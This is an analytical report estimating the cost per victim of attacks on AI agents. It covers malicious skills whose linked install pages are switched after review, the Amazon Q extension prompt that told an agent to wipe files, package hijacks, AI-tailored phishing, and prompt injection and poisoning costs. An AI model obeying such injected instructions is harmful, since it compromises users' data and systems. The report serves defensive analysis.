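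The skill told the agent to install some Google software by following the documentation at a web address that AIR controlled. The address first led to Google's real documentation. AIR tested the skill against several scanners, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA and the ones built into the skill marketplace skills.sh. The scanners examined only the skill's own files and marked it as safe. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page at that address to tell agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, and AIR counted replies from about 26,000 agents.

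Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, compared AIR's story with the submission, the review and the skill itself, which are all public on GitHub. The skill was still available three months after AIR's announcement. It tells the agent to treat the linked documentation as authoritative, install whatever is missing and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe points out that a guide to any new software tool might sensibly contain the same instructions. Only the web address was wrong, and a reviewer would have to know the address of Google's real page to notice. A separate directory, awesomeskills.dev, lists the skill as *wshobson/brand-landingpage*, under the name of the repository's owner, so AIR benefited from the owner's reputation there too.

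These traces support AIR's account of the method, but AIR is the only source for the figure of 26,000 agents and for the claims that some belonged to corporate accounts and that preparation took less than an hour. The Hacker News advises scepticism about the scale because AIR used the same report to promote a skill marketplace it was launching.

If the count is accurate, it is more informative than a download figure, because each of those agents ran the script and a harmful version would have compromised it. Suppose the labour, web address and advertisement cost $1,000 in total. The attack would then have cost about 4 cents per agent, or 38 cents if the true number was only 2,600. Only the advertising has a noticeable marginal cost, because showing an advertisement to more people costs more, whereas the cost of the borrowed stars doesn't depend on how many people see them.

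A more general weakness of scanners is that an attacker can keep revising a skill until it passes, and has to do that work only once. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this weakness three weeks before AIR's report, when it bypassed the malicious-skill detector of another marketplace, ClawHub, as well as Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, presents a dataset of 67,453 skill versions on which different scanners disagree, so a skill that passes one may fail another.

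Attackers can also fake popularity. In *Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery (Island)*, Neely (2026) describes 88 GitHub repositories whose stars, copies and development histories attackers had fabricated. When researchers at the security company Island asked ChatGPT for the best tools for a certain task, one of these repositories was among its top recommendations. The researchers could not tell which signals had led to the recommendation, but being recommended saves an attacker the cost of advertising.

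### Cloned skills with 1.7 million installs

A real attacker used the same delayed switch in July 2026. Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the campaign from GitHub records and archived web pages. On 2 July the attacker copied the code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub account with a similar name. The copy included Paperclip's skills, which appeared on skills.sh by 5 July and were still harmless. On 11 July the attacker changed the skills' installation guide. Agents that followed the new guide ran a program that searched more than 100 locations for passwords and access keys and sent the contents to the attacker.

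By then the skills already had thousands of installs, and on the day of the change they ranked eighth on the marketplace's trending list. They stayed available until 2 August. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

The same attacker had less success on PyPI, where outside researchers and companies check new packages for malware. Defenders spotted the first malicious package in under two hours and the second within an hour, while the skills went unnoticed for about three weeks after they became malicious. Downloads of both PyPI projects continued after discovery, until 26 July.

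The cloned skills showed more than 1.7 million installs in total by the time they were removed. Zenity warns that this is not a count of people and that the number of victims is unknown. The total also seems to count the same installations several times. On 11 July, the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and the six skills together showed 46,600, almost six times as many. The six counts must therefore have been nearly equal, as they would be if people usually installed the whole set at once. Several of the skills later showed close to 300,000 installs each, so if people did install the skills together, the 1.7 million total corresponds to roughly 300,000 installations of the set.

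Even 300,000 may be too high. An automated system that reinstalls its skills every day can raise the install count each time, and an attacker can do the same to reach the trending list. One skill showed 2,264 installs three days after the attacker created the copy. That looks suspicious, although Zenity doesn't report that anyone manipulated the counters. The malicious instructions were also in a guide that agents were meant to open only when installing or starting Paperclip, so many agents with the skill may never have read them.

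TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity found dozens of other skills that were malicious or behaved dangerously, as well as hundreds of empty package names that somebody appeared to be holding for later attacks. The headline mentions victims alongside 1.7 million downloads, but the article says nobody knows how many people the attack harmed.

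### How common are malicious skills?

Publishing another copy of a malicious skill takes so little effort that attackers publish them in bulk. In early 2026, a personal agent called OpenClaw became popular, along with ClawHub, its skill marketplace. OpenSourceMalware found 28 malicious skills published between 27 and 29 January, and another 386 published between 31 January and 2 February. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and relied on a single control server. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) also reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills at the start of February. Hundreds of listings reach more users than one, but if they all rely on the same server, defenders have only one address to block.

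Estimates of the share of malicious skills depend heavily on what each company counts. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that the antivirus company ESET analysed about 900,000 skills and judged more than 3,000 of them, or about one in 300, to be malicious. ESET called another group, about eight times as large, suspicious. According to SiliconANGLE, AIR filters out roughly 27% of the add-ons and skills it finds online, which is about 80 times the share ESET judged malicious.

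Many warnings concern careless work. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, classified the problems it had found in one registry and traced 81.1% to developers' oversights, such as errors in documentation, and 18.9% to hostile intent. These percentages don't measure how often people install the malicious skills, and one popular malicious skill can reach more people than thousands that nobody downloads.

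ClawHub added automatic scanning after the February attacks. Unit 42 studied the following months and still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked, which ClawHub deleted after Unit 42 reported them. That is far fewer than the hundreds in February, so the scanning probably helped, although Unit 42 could find only what its methods can detect. In October, VirusTotal analysed 35,878 skills for Part III of its series on malicious skills. A separate VirusTotal article, *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), covers skills that hide their instructions to the agent from the people who check them.

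### Taking over a component that people already use

The second route can reach many people within hours. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) is Amazon's own account of a July 2025 attack on the extension, which adds an AI programming assistant to a widely used code editor. An access token, a kind of password for software, gave Amazon's build system more power over the extension's code than it needed. An attacker obtained the token and used it to add malicious code to the public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included this code in version 1.84.0.

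The added code contained a prompt that told an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The code never ran because the attacker had made a syntax error. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reported that the attacker wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater".

The attacker added the code on 13 July and Amazon released it on 17 July. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* says the code was discovered on 23 July, so the malicious version was available for about six days. The OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025), an AI-written incident summary, puts the number of exposed users at nearly a million. That closely matches Red Hot Cyber's figure of more than 950,000 installs, but that figure is the extension's all-time total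 across every version. AWS doesn't say how many people received version 1.84.0, but it does say that the code failed to change anything on customers' systems.

The attack on Nx, a tool for building JavaScript software, did find victims a month later. Nx's *S1ngularity* explains that a flaw in an automated process on GitHub let attackers steal the token for publishing Nx packages on the npm registry. On 26 August 2025 they used it to publish malicious versions, which were available for about four hours before the registry removed them. Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise* counts 19 of these versions, all published within about two hours.

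The malicious versions searched each computer for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets, then published what they found in a new repository under the victim's GitHub account. The attackers therefore needed no server of their own to store the stolen data. *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c* (Harel, 2025) describes this as the first known attack to use AI command-line tools on victims' computers to help search for and extract data.

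Because the stolen data was public, outsiders could count some of the harm. TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* counts more than 1,400 of these repositories, while Wiz's *s1ngularity* reports thousands, along with more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and roughly 20,000 files. One account could have several such repositories, so the number of victims is only approximate. The repository count is still far better evidence than a download count, since each repository shows that the malicious code ran on somebody's system.

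GitHub hid the repositories on the morning of 27 August, more than eight hours after the first malicious version appeared, but criminals and researchers had already downloaded the contents. A second wave began on 28 August. According to StepSecurity, attackers used the stolen credentials to make organisations' private repositories public, so one developer's installation could harm a whole company.

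### Inheriting users through a name or a link

After the attack, Nx adopted npm's "trusted publishing", which lets the registry accept new versions from an approved repository, so developers no longer need a long-lived publishing token that somebody could steal. In October 2026 a flaw in this system became public. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, explains that npm recognised the approved repository by its name instead of its permanent identification number. Somebody else who later acquired that name might be able to publish under the original project's trusted status without stealing anything.

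The security company Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, which together had over ten million downloads. That total covers the packages' whole history, so it measures their popularity rather than how many people an attack would reach. GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported it.

Bloom also found that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and as many as 350 on a programmer's. Any of these installations could bring in a malicious version, and a person may never look at most of them. Bloom blocked one customer's agent from installing one of the vulnerable packages. The figures all come from Bloom, whose customers may not be typical.

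Attackers can take over agents even more cheaply by registering abandoned web addresses. Some skills direct agents to fetch instructions or software from an address that its owner has let lapse, like the expired image domains that Carlini and colleagues could have bought for $60 a year. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* reports that AIR found 925 skills with such dead links, registered the addresses and gained control of about 134,000 agents. If each skill used a separate address and each address cost $10, the total would be $9,250, or about 7 cents per agent. Sequoia has invested in AIR, so the reported number of agents needs the same caution as AIR's figure of 26,000.

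Some addresses never belonged to the skill's author. Programmers often invent a placeholder address for an example without checking who owns it. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) describes placeholder addresses that now lead some visitors to scams. The security company Manifold found them in 349 skills and in 359,000 files on GitHub. Whoever controls these addresses now has links in all these files without having edited any of them.

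### Malware that spreads through its victims

In the attacks described so far, the attacker has to publish every malicious component himself or find a new way into each project. With self-spreading malware, he only has to cause the first infection. Some people who install the malicious package maintain packages of their own. The malware steals their publishing tokens and uses them to release infected versions of those packages, whose users become the next targets.

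A simple model shows when such an attack takes off. Let r be the average number of new victims that each victim leads to:

r = share of victims who can publish packages × new victims reached through each of them

If 1% of victims maintain packages and each of those maintainers passes the malware to 50 people, r is 0.5. An attack with 100 initial victims then leads to another 50, then 25, until it stops at about 200 in total. If each maintainer passes it to 150 people instead, r is 1.5 and every round is larger than the last. After ten further rounds the total exceeds 17,000 victims, although the attacker has spent no more than before. Real outbreaks slow down as defenders react and fewer people are left to infect.

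An attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, shows how quickly the first step can happen. According to Live in the Future, a small technology site, the attackers compromised one automated build process and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes. The malware then spread by itself to companies in several industries. The site cites Unit 42's estimate that the affected packages had been downloaded 520 million times in total. That is many times the number of professional programmers in the world, so most of the downloads must have been repeats or made by automated systems.

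Skills can also help an attack spread. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) lists propagation as one of five techniques found in OpenClaw skills, and calls the skills that use it "semantic worms". In November 2026, AIR reported a campaign that imitated popular skills to install a Windows program that steals data. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) cites AIR's count of 487 public repositories that still contained the malware. Of these, 413 were GitHub forks, and 20 belonged to real developers and received the malware through a stolen token. So far this looks more like occasional reuse of stolen access than a self-sustaining outbreak.

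### Why downloads are not victims

A download counter goes up whenever a person or program requests a file. Companies often test software on fresh virtual computers that download every package again for each test, and registries, search tools and security scanners also fetch copies. Even a person who downloads a malicious version may never run the harmful part, or may run it where there is nothing to steal.

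Suppose a malicious package has 100,000 downloads, of which 60% are automated or repeat installs. That leaves 40,000 separate users. If the harmful part runs for 10% of them, the attack has

100,000 × 40% × 10% = 4,000 victims

If the attack cost $1,000, it would come to one cent per download but 25 cents per victim. For the cloned Paperclip skills, the same assumed percentages would give 68,000 victims if the displayed 1.7 million installs were accurate, but 12,000 if the real number was 300,000. Neither figure is an estimate of what happened, because nobody has measured the two percentages for that campaign.

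Automated installs can cause harm, because an automated build system may hold the keys to a company's servers or the token for publishing its software. Wiz found that the Nx malware had run in some of these systems. A count of victims should therefore exclude repeat installs and empty test machines, but include automated systems that held something worth stealing.

The table compares the most prominent number for each case with what it counts.

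| Case | Prominent number | What it counts | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR's test skill | 26,000 | Agents that ran the harmless script, according to AIR | None, since the script was harmless |
| Cloned Paperclip skills | 1.7 million | Displayed installs, added up across related skills | Unknown |
| Amazon Q extension | 950,000 | All installs of the extension, in any version | None, according to AWS |
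| Nx packages | More than 1,400 | Public repositories of stolen data | Probably more than 1,000 accounts |
| npm publishing flaw | 10 million | Past downloads of vulnerable packages | Not a count of attacks |
| TanStack packages | 520 million | Cumulative downloads | Unknown |

Many of the figures in this area come from companies that sell security products or services, including AIR, Zenity, VirusTotal, ESET, Unit 42, Wiz, Kaspersky, StepSecurity, Bloom, Manifold and Island. Other researchers can often check their technical findings easily by examining the same files, but reporting a large number of exposed users also helps these companies advertise. AWS and Nx have the opposite interest in making their own incidents look small. In the Nx case, several groups used the public repositories to make independent counts, and they agree at least that the attack exposed well over a thousand sets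 of data.

### Where each defence interrupts the attack

| Step in the attack | Defence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker publishes a component or an update | Review before release | Linked pages can change afterwards |
| Users receive the malicious version | Pinned versions, which stay the same until the user changes them | Useful security updates also have to wait |
| The harmful part runs | Limited permissions | Many tasks need access to valuable data |
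| The attack reaches more people | Fast removal and cancellation of stolen tokens | Installed copies remain |

Review works best when somebody controls where components come from. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) considers it plausible that an organisation can keep out malicious skills by restricting their sources and deciding who may approve them, whereas public marketplaces let anyone install a skill with one click. Reviewers also have to check every page a skill sends the agent to, and check again when it changes. Human approval can also protect publishing. Nx now requires a person to approve each release, so a stolen token alone should no longer be enough to publish one.

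Pinning a version protects existing users from a takeover, because their computers don't install the new version until someone chooses to. It would not have helped against AIR's skill, whose own files never changed. A waiting period for new versions offers similar protection if it lasts long enough. One day would have worked for Nx, whose malicious versions disappeared within hours, but Amazon Q would have required about a week and the cloned skills more than three weeks. Waiting relies on someone else to discover the problem, so it would work less well if everyone waited.

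Limiting an agent's permissions mainly reduces the severity of an attack. The security researcher Olejnik writes, "Permissions define the blast radius, not the intent." An agent that designs web pages doesn't need the keys to a company's servers, and without them a malicious skill has much less to steal. Limited permissions can also slow self-spreading malware, which must find a publishing token before it can infect anyone else. Keeping these tokens off the computers where agents work lowers r, and the outbreak dies out once r falls below one, even if some maintainers remain careless.

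Removing a malicious component quickly limits how many people install it. If installs arrive at a steady rate, a component that stays available for two hours reaches less than 1% as many people as one that stays available for 22 days. The attacker's fixed cost is the same, so the fixed cost per victim is more than 200 times higher when the component is removed after two hours. The gap between PyPI and skills.sh in Zenity's case suggests that skill marketplaces could benefit a lot from the kind of outside monitoring that package registries already have.

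But removing a skill or package from a marketplace doesn't remove it from the computers where it's already installed. Amazon had to ask customers to delete version 1.84.0 themselves, and people who installed the cloned Paperclip skills have to find and remove them by hand. They also need to replace any password or key the malware may have copied, since deleting a skill doesn't recover what it has already sent.

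## When AI makes tailored attacks cheap

All the attacks described so far reach many people because the attacker can reuse something, such as a prompt, a false news post or a malicious package. AI may let attackers reach many people without this reuse, by preparing a separate attack for each victim at very little cost. How far one exploit spreads would then be a less reliable guide to how much a vulnerability matters.

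*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, the 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues that also supplied the profit formula for exploits, argues that attackers have had to choose between breadth (reaching many targets) and depth (putting great effort into one valuable target, such as a bank). Skilled human work was too scarce for both, so ordinary people seldom had to fear a targeted attack, as Herley had argued. A language model can read documents, write code and find its way around an unfamiliar system without supervision. Carlini and colleagues therefore expected attacks to become both broad and deep. Rarely used software would become worth attacking, and attackers would be able to exploit each victim individually.

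### Rarely used software

Criminals have mostly ignored programs with few users because the fixed cost of an exploit is hard to recover. If an exploit costs $1,000 and the program has 500 users, the attacker has to earn $2 per user to break even. AI could make these programs worth attacking by lowering the fixed cost.

To test the idea, Carlini and colleagues picked 200 Chrome extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet search their code for flaws. The model flagged 54 extensions, and the researchers confirmed flaws in 19 of them. Three of the flaws were serious. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw.

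That figure excludes the cost of checking, which the researchers did by hand because the model couldn't yet test its own findings. If each of the 54 reports took an hour to check at $50 an hour, labour would add $2,700, and each serious flaw would cost $990. Carlini and colleagues concluded that such attacks were unlikely to be profitable at 2025 prices, but would become profitable if equally capable models became much cheaper.

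The flaws also tend to go unfixed. The researchers wrote to the developers of the vulnerable extensions, and only one replied and fixed the problem. Another extension took its settings from a web address that had expired, so anyone could have bought the address and used it to attack every user.

### Passwords and secrets in the Enron emails

Ransomware attackers demand the same thing from every victim, a payment to restore their files. A victim with good backups may pay nothing for that but a great deal to keep one particular email private.

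Carlini and colleagues tested how well a language model finds such valuable material in a public collection of half a million emails to and from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They first searched for passwords, using either an ordinary scanning tool or a language model. In the table, precision is the share of reported passwords that were real.

| Method | Cost of searching all the emails | Passwords found | Precision |
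|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scanning tool | about $1.50 | slightly over 300 | just under 70% |
| Language model | roughly $60–100 | over 600 | above 95% |

On average, the scanning tool cost about half a cent per password and the language model 10 to 17 cents. But for an attacker who can already get 300 passwords for $1.50 with the tool, the relevant cost is that of the 300 more the model finds. Carlini and colleagues calculate that the model is worth using if a password is worth more than about $0.40. The rounded figures in the table give a lower threshold of $0.20 to $0.33, since an extra $58.50 to $98.50 buys about 300 more. Both calculations assume that checking for false alarms costs nothing. The tool produced about 130 and the model about 30, so any cost of checking would favour the model.

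A modern inbox would probably contain fewer passwords, because people now seldom share them by email. The comparison between the two methods is more informative than the counts, and the model's price matters most. GPT-4o mini found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of the price. Another price drop of that size would make the model cheaper than the scanning tool.

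The language model also found passwords in languages where the scanning tool missed most of them. When the researchers translated a sample of the emails, the tool found fewer than a tenth as many passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin as in English. The model's results varied by only about 6% between languages.

Finding material for blackmail was harder. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone that person wrote to. It correctly identified one employee who was having an affair with a colleague, although no single email stated this outright. Running this search on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, or at least $20 per employee. At that price, the attack made sense only against people likely to have both secrets and money.

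### What a tailored email costs

Phishing is the clearest case of a cheap attack that used to be expensive to tailor. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, collected public Instagram posts from 200 people and had five language models write phishing emails based on them. The models produced 17,916 emails, and 10 to 15 posts per person were enough. The tailoring was fairly thin, since a typical email used only one or two real details and the model invented the rest.

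Seventy volunteers then rated emails for suspiciousness on a five-point scale. The AI-written emails averaged 2.75, the harmless office emails shown alongside them 3.11, and real phishing emails 4.44. The volunteers were not the people the emails addressed, and nobody sent the emails to real targets, so the study shows that the emails looked plausible but not how many people would fall for them.

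Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues put the cost of writing an email at 0.2 to 0.4 cents, and under one cent even with the most expensive model. Their own figures suggest about 1.2 cents for GPT-4, which used about 553 input tokens and 208 output tokens per email, at quoted prices of $10 and $30 per million tokens respectively.

Even the higher figure is tiny compared with the cost of an hour of human work. The $2,800 that bought 386 hours of individual attention in Herley's example would pay for writing about 230,000 tailored emails. By his doubling test, these emails would still count as a targeted attack, but at about a cent for each additional email, the attacker can afford to target nearly everyone.

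Writing is only one of the attacker's costs, however. The email has to get past spam filters, the recipient has to believe it, and the attacker has to turn the stolen password into money. Suppose an attacker writes 10,000 emails for $120 and spends another $1,000 on addresses, sending accounts and fake websites. Half of the emails arrive, 10% of the people who receive one give up a password, and the attacker makes money from 5% of the passwords. The number of people who lose money is

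10,000 × 50% × 10% × 5% = 25

Each of them costs the attacker $44.80. If writing were free, the cost would fall only to $40, but halving any one of the three percentages would double it to $89.60. These percentages are invented, and the study measured none of them. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues also expect AI to shift the main difficulty from writing emails to delivering them.

### AI agents in real attacks

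By September 2026 criminals were using AI agents to carry out attacks as well as to write. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a case investigated by Google, in which a group seeking money stole thousands of third-party passwords, keys and other credentials. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the group first broke into an organisation's cloud account. It then combined an AI coding chatbot with prewritten instructions to create agents that scanned for credentials, fixed their own technical problems and changed network addresses without an operator.

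The case is strong evidence that agents make theft faster, but weaker evidence that they tailor it, because the agents followed the same playbooks throughout. There may also be fewer victims than stolen credentials, since one person can have several and some may no longer work.

A case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) comes closer to what Carlini and colleagues predicted. A Russian-speaking criminal found one way into an AI company's systems, then tried it on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, with small adaptations for each. Anthropic writes that AI makes "unique and obscure configurations" easy to understand and exploit, so having an unusual system no longer offers much protection. In another case, attackers took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. The attackers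 reached so many organisations partly through an old method, breaking into a software supplier that all of them used.

Attackers have also begun to search rarely used software in bulk. One operator in Anthropic's report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used a conventional scanner to search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code, so not all of the change is due to AI. AI agents can then use what such a search finds. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers whose agents looked for exposed application keys on GitHub and then used them in various ways inside the organisations they had compromised.

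Attackers don't always pay for the AI either. For about three weeks, members of one extortion group used a key stolen from a victim to attack other organisations, while the key's owner was charged for the computing. With a stolen key, they would not have had to pay the $60–100 that made the Enron search look expensive.

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, explains in *Offense at Scale* why cheaper tailored attacks matter for small organisations. A software company with 50 employees has been fairly safe from expert attackers, even with poor defences, because those attackers had more valuable targets. Irregular calls this protection "attacker scarcity" and expects it to weaken as the cost per target falls. AI can weaken it just by speeding up the steps that used to require an expert, even if it doesn't carry out the whole attack. Irregular gives no dollar figures,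 so its analysis supports a fall in cost but not an estimate of its size.

Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026), however, found that most AI-enabled activity in the first half of 2026 added to existing methods instead of replacing them. Anthropic also says it selected its most notable cases, which are not typical of misuse.

### What remains expensive

The effort needed to find a flaw and write an exploit is falling quickly. In September, Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous series of attacks in real use. Two months later, it reported the first case of attackers automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws with no human involved (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). The AI agent compared popular web applications before and after a security update to find what the update had fixed, then wrote an exploit and ran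 it. Its choice of popular applications suggests that a large user base still attracts attackers even when exploits take little work. Google also noted that many AI-written exploits don't work, so a person or a program still has to test them.

Attackers also still struggle to avoid detection. Google found that current attack tools give up stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) similarly reports distinctive traces in the campaigns it covers. *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in December Perplexity, an AI search company, blocked an autonomous agent looking for its cloud credentials, but that related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies.

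Well-defended organisations may be able to keep up at moderate cost. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models a target with n layers of defence, each of which fails with probability p. If an attacker makes A independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through every layer is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)^A

With ten layers of defense that each fail 43% of the time, five attempts have about a 0.1% chance of success. If AI lets the attacker make 5,000 attempts, eight or nine more layers bring the chance back to about 0.1%. Each added layer multiplies the number of attempts the attacker needs by about 2.3, so the defender can offset a thousandfold increase in attempts without doubling the number of layers.

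The result depends on the layers failing independently. A stolen administrator's password may let an attacker through several at once, and most of the break-ins in Anthropic's account of the extortion group began with stolen credentials. A company with 50 employees may also have only two or three layers. Lohn's model is therefore more reassuring for banks than for the small organisations that Irregular worries about.

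People and banks also slow attackers down. Lohn points out that a phishing attack can go only as fast as its recipients fall for it, and that defenders can delay risky actions, for instance by requiring human approval. Carlini and colleagues had a model operate a real bank's website as malicious code on the page might, and it filled in a $500 transfer for about $3 in fees. But the bank asks for a second confirmation before it sends money to a new recipient, which would have stopped the attack.

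Criminals get around this obstacle by selling stolen data, sharing the proceeds with extortion gangs, or threatening to publish what they took. One group in Anthropic's report sought $1.5–2.5 million for a single company's data. Selling is quick but brings in less per victim, while extortion works best against organisations that can pay. Direct theft may be getting easier too. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports an official Indian warning that attackers are abusing trusted business procedures to trigger payments. In most known cases, though, there is much better evidence that AI provides cheap labour for breaking in than for getting paid.

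### Counting many small exploits together

When exploits are cheap, people assessing flaws should consider their combined reach. Suppose AI can produce a working exploit for each of 1,000 programs at $50 apiece, and each program has 500 users. If no one uses more than one of the programs, the attacker reaches 500,000 people for $50,000, or 10 cents each. A single $50,000 exploit for a program with 500,000 users would cost the same per person. But someone assessing the flaws one at a time would give each small program a reach of 500 and might ignore all of them.

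An estimate of a flaw's reach should therefore include everyone who can be attacked cheaply in the same way, even if each group of users requires a separate exploit. How cheap an attack must be depends on how much the attacker can expect to gain from each target. Flaws in small programs may also take longer to fix, since 1,000 programs need updates from 1,000 developers, while one update can protect all the users of a popular program.

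## Cost per victim compared across the four kinds of attack

The cost per victim depends on the attacker's fixed and marginal costs, the number of targets the attack reaches, and the share of those it compromises. No public case includes all four numbers. Researchers can estimate what it costs to find a jailbreak or a prompt injection, but nobody has counted the people harmed by jailbreaks or the agents that read injections. For hijacked software, outsiders can count downloads, but only the attackers know what they spent.

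The table marks each entry as measured (M), estimated (E) or unknown. It includes false news posts, which aren't strictly one of the four kinds of attack but reach agents in much the same way as injections. It also includes a new case, the hijacking of LiteLLM, a tool that lets programs use many companies' AI models through one interface. Attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI in March 2026.

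| Attack | Fixed cost | Marginal cost | Reach | Share of targets compromised | Delay before harm | Who can fix it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak | $58 to over $14,200 in fees (E) | Query fees for each reuse (E) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Company hosting the model, speed unknown; nobody for downloaded copies |
| Prompt injection on a public page | $12–200 (E) | Almost nothing (E) | Unknown | 2.5–53% in reruns; 1.6% for injections found online (M) | Minutes after an agent reads it (E) | Site owner, speed unknown; model developer, months (E) |
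| False news post | Under $1 (E) | Nothing (E) | Unknown | 62% (M) | Minutes (E) | Platform or broker, speed unknown |
| Poisoned web comments | $1,900–8,200 (E) | Almost nothing (E) | Unknown | Unknown for large models | Months (E) | Model developer, months after release (E) |
| New malicious skill (AIR's test) | About $1,000 (E) | Advertising, amount unknown | About 26,000 agents (M, by AIR alone) | Unknown | Until the attacker changes the linked page (M) | Marketplace; 22 days for the cloned Paperclip skills (M) |
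| Hijacked package (Nx) | Unknown | Almost nothing (E) | Unknown | Unknown, but probably over 1,000 victims (E) | Minutes after installation (E) | Registry, about four hours (M) |
| Hijacked package (LiteLLM) | Unknown | Almost nothing (E) | 47,000–119,000 downloads (M) | Unknown | Soon after installation (E) | Registry, about 40 minutes (M) |

The fixed cost of an injection can be estimated from the prize money in Gray Swan's 2026 competition and an assumed wage. Each attempt cost about 15 cents in prizes and 83 cents in labour, at two minutes per attempt and $25 an hour. A success took 12 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cost about $12, and 200 against Claude Opus 4.5, which cost about $200. The average success cost about $31. Dziemian and colleagues report success rates of 4.8% against agents that use tools such as email and 2.5% against agents that write software, so a success cost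 about $20 against the first kind and $39 against the second.

### Where the formula gives a figure

AIR's test skill comes closest to a complete case if every agent that ran its script counts as a victim, although the number is AIR's own and its spending is a guess. If AIR spent between $500 and $5,000 and the true number of agents was between 2,600 and 26,000, the limits are

$500 / 26,000 ≈ 2 cents and $5,000 / 2,600 ≈ $1.92 per victim.

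The number of victims in the Nx attack is better established than its cost. With at least 1,000 victims, every $1,000 the attackers spent added at most $1 to the cost per victim. If the attack took 100 hours of work worth $100 an hour, that labor cost $10 or less per victim.

For the LiteLLM attack, only download counts are available, and they disagree. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counts 46,996 downloads of the malicious versions in 46 minutes, while PyPI (2026) gives more than 119,000 during the attack. If, as in the earlier example, 40% of downloads came from separate users and the harmful part ran for 10% of those, there would be between 1,900 and 4,800 victims, and an attack costing $10,000 would cost $2.10 to $5.30 per victim.

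The 10% is the weakest of these assumptions, because it depends on where the attackers put their code. In November 2026, attackers hijacked Microsoft's official Python package for building AI agents. SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) reports that the malware ran whenever Python started, even if no program used the package, so most installations were probably exposed. Two months earlier, attackers hijacked MemOS, software that gives agents a long-term memory. The Taiwanese news report *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026) says that the malware in the npm version ran when an agent started or recalled a memory, so someone who installed it but never ran the agent may have escaped.

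For injections the reach is missing, but the formula can show how many readers an attacker would need. At a fixed cost of $31 and no marginal cost, the cost per victim falls to $1 when

readers = $31 / share compromised

That is 58 readers at a success rate of 53%, about 1,240 at 2.5%, and about 1,940 at the 1.6% that Khodayari and colleagues measured for injections already on the web. A busy page could plausibly have that many AI readers, but nobody has published a count.

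A false news post is so cheap that its cost per victim is low even with few readers. The post costs about 43 cents, made up of a cent for the text and a minute of labour. At a 62% success rate, the expected cost per victim is 69 cents with one reader and 0.07 cents with 1,000. The success rate depends on how the owner has set up the agent. In a smaller test by Wang and Saxena, false reports changed 70% of the agent's decisions in an aggressive trading mode and 28% in a conservative one. On the three stocks tested, a false report worked every time, even among 240 other headlines.

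For poisoning, the formula gives only hypothetical figures. Planting 250 documents through web comments would take 190,000 to 820,000 attempts, or $1,900 to $8,200 at one cent each. If 100 of the model's users became victims, the cost per victim would be $19 to $82. But the 250-document figure comes from the experiment that made models produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents to plant a backdoor that made agents run an attacker's program. If web comments could carry those documents and survived filtering equally often, planting them would take about 385 million attempts and cost $3.8 million. Hu and colleagues didn't establish the minimum number of documents needed, so the real cost may be much lower.

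### Why jailbreaks have no figure

The number of victims from jailbreaks is unknown because people who get harmful information from one still have to act on it, and nobody has measured how often they try or succeed.

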